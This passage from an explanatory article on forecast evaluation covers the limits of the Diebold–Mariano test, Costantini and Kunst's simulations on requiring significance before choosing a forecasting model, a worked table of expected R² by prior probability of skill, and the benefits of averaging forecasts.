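It also leaves out estimation error. If a signal has an R² of 0.5% and ten coefficients are estimated from 4,000 training days, the fitted forecast's expected R² falls to 0.25%. Showing that this forecast beats a forecast of zero would take about 29,700 days, or 119 years. The Clark–West test, which only checks whether the features contain a signal, would need about 1,900 days.

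The Diebold–Mariano test can also miss a model's skill when that skill changes over time. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that the test loses power when one forecast is better in only part of the sample, and may have none if the advantage changes sign. Suppose a model has an R² of +0.5% in half the years, and its forecasts in the other half are pure noise of the same size. Its R² in the noisy years is −0.5%, so its average gain is zero.

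Finally, the loss differences must be independent over time. Positive autocorrelation increases the time needed to detect a difference between models, and Coroneo and Iacone suspect that it explains the insignificant result in their inflation example.

The 61 years refer to one skilled cell among 240 independent ones. If the cells are correlated, a threshold derived from the loss differences is lower and the wait is shorter.

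### Should a forecaster wait for significance?

In *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, Costantini and Kunst object to keeping the simple model unless a rival is significantly better. Two different models are almost never exactly equally accurate, so the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is implausible. Comparing errors on held-back data is already a way of selecting a model, and adding a significance test can favour the simple model too much.

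In *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) tested this objection with four kinds of simulated data. In each, they compared a simple and a more complex model over the second half of a series, then used one of them to forecast the next value. One selection rule chose the model with the lower MSE. Another chose the complex model only if it had the lower MSE and passed a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level.

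In the first design, each value depended on the previous value and the previous random shock, and the simple model ignored that shock. The test improved the forecasts when the shock had little or no influence and made them worse otherwise. Its benefits were smaller with 100 observations than with 50.

In the second design, neither model was correct in most settings, but the simple one usually forecast better. In an early version of the experiment, using the test did better than choosing the lower MSE alone in 34 of 48 settings with 100 observations, and worse in ten. With 200 observations, it did better in 25 and worse in 12. The third design imitated US economic growth, and the two rules had almost the same average error. With 100 observations, the test led to the better forecast in 123 of 1,000 runs and the worse one in 122.

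The fourth design imitated British inflation. The paper's table of results shows that the test improved accuracy there, although the paper's conclusion states the opposite. With 200 observations, the MSE was 0.191 without the test and 0.183 with it. Always using the simple model also gave 0.183.

The published version, Costantini and Kunst (2021), reports some gains from testing in small samples but concludes that the evidence against testing outweighs the evidence for it. The pattern across the designs, however, suggests that testing helps when the simple model is usually the better forecaster and hurts otherwise.

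The running example makes this condition more precise. Suppose a forecaster chooses one configuration in advance, and its true R² is either +1% (skilled) or −1% (useless). After 250 test days, the forecaster either uses the configuration or forecasts zero. The table gives the expected R² of the resulting forecasts. In the last column, the forecaster ignores the test data and multiplies every forecast by the probability that the configuration is skilled.

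| Probability of skill | Take the lower MSE | Require significance at 5% | Multiply by the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.29% | +0.09% | +0.25% |
| 25% | +0.03% | +0.04% | +0.06% |
| 10% | −0.12% | +0.01% | +0.01% |

Choosing the model with the lower MSE is better than requiring significance if the probability of skill is above about 26%. Skill is rare in daily returns, so there it makes sense to require significance before replacing the benchmark. The objection to requiring significance is also weaker when the forecaster has searched many models. Costantini and Kunst simulated only two models at a time, although they expect the main results to hold for more. The best of 240 useless cells will almost always have a lower MSE than the zero forecast, so a forecaster who picks the lower MSE will almost always adopt a forecast with a true R² of −1%.

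Choosing a forecast therefore requires a different standard from claiming a discovery. A forecaster has to use some forecast, and a wrong choice in either direction makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The forecaster can still use the model with the lower MSE when the p-value is 0.3, particularly if there were good reasons to expect it to work. A researcher who writes that the model beats the benchmark is asking others to believe a claim about future data, and can instead report that the evidence is insufficient.

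### Averaging instead of picking one

A forecaster can also average forecasts instead of choosing a single model. Averaging a forecast with zero halves it, which reduces the expected loss from 1% to 0.25% if the configuration is useless and keeps three quarters of the gain if it is skilled.

Averaging many models reduces noise in a similar way. The average of 48 independent useless forecasts has an expected R² of about −0.02%, compared with −1% for the one that scored best. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, the average still has an expected R² of about −0.9%. If just one of the 48 independent forecasts is skilled, the average gains only 0.02%, because the other 47 dilute it.

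*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) reviews theory showing that choosing a single model can be worse than using a suitable weighted average of the candidates. *From Many Models, One* (2025) notes that equal weights often perform best in practice, and cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that even the ideal weights may be only slightly better than equal weights.

In *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), a study of intensive-care measurements from five databases, combining models reduced the error by 8.7% on average compared with the best single model. Picking the best model for each variable reduced it by 3.8%. The researchers decided how to combine the models before scoring the combination on held-out data. These series are much easier to forecast than daily returns, so the gain may not be the same size for returns.

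An average also counts as a configuration, so trying several sets of weights on the test data and reporting the best is another search over configurations.
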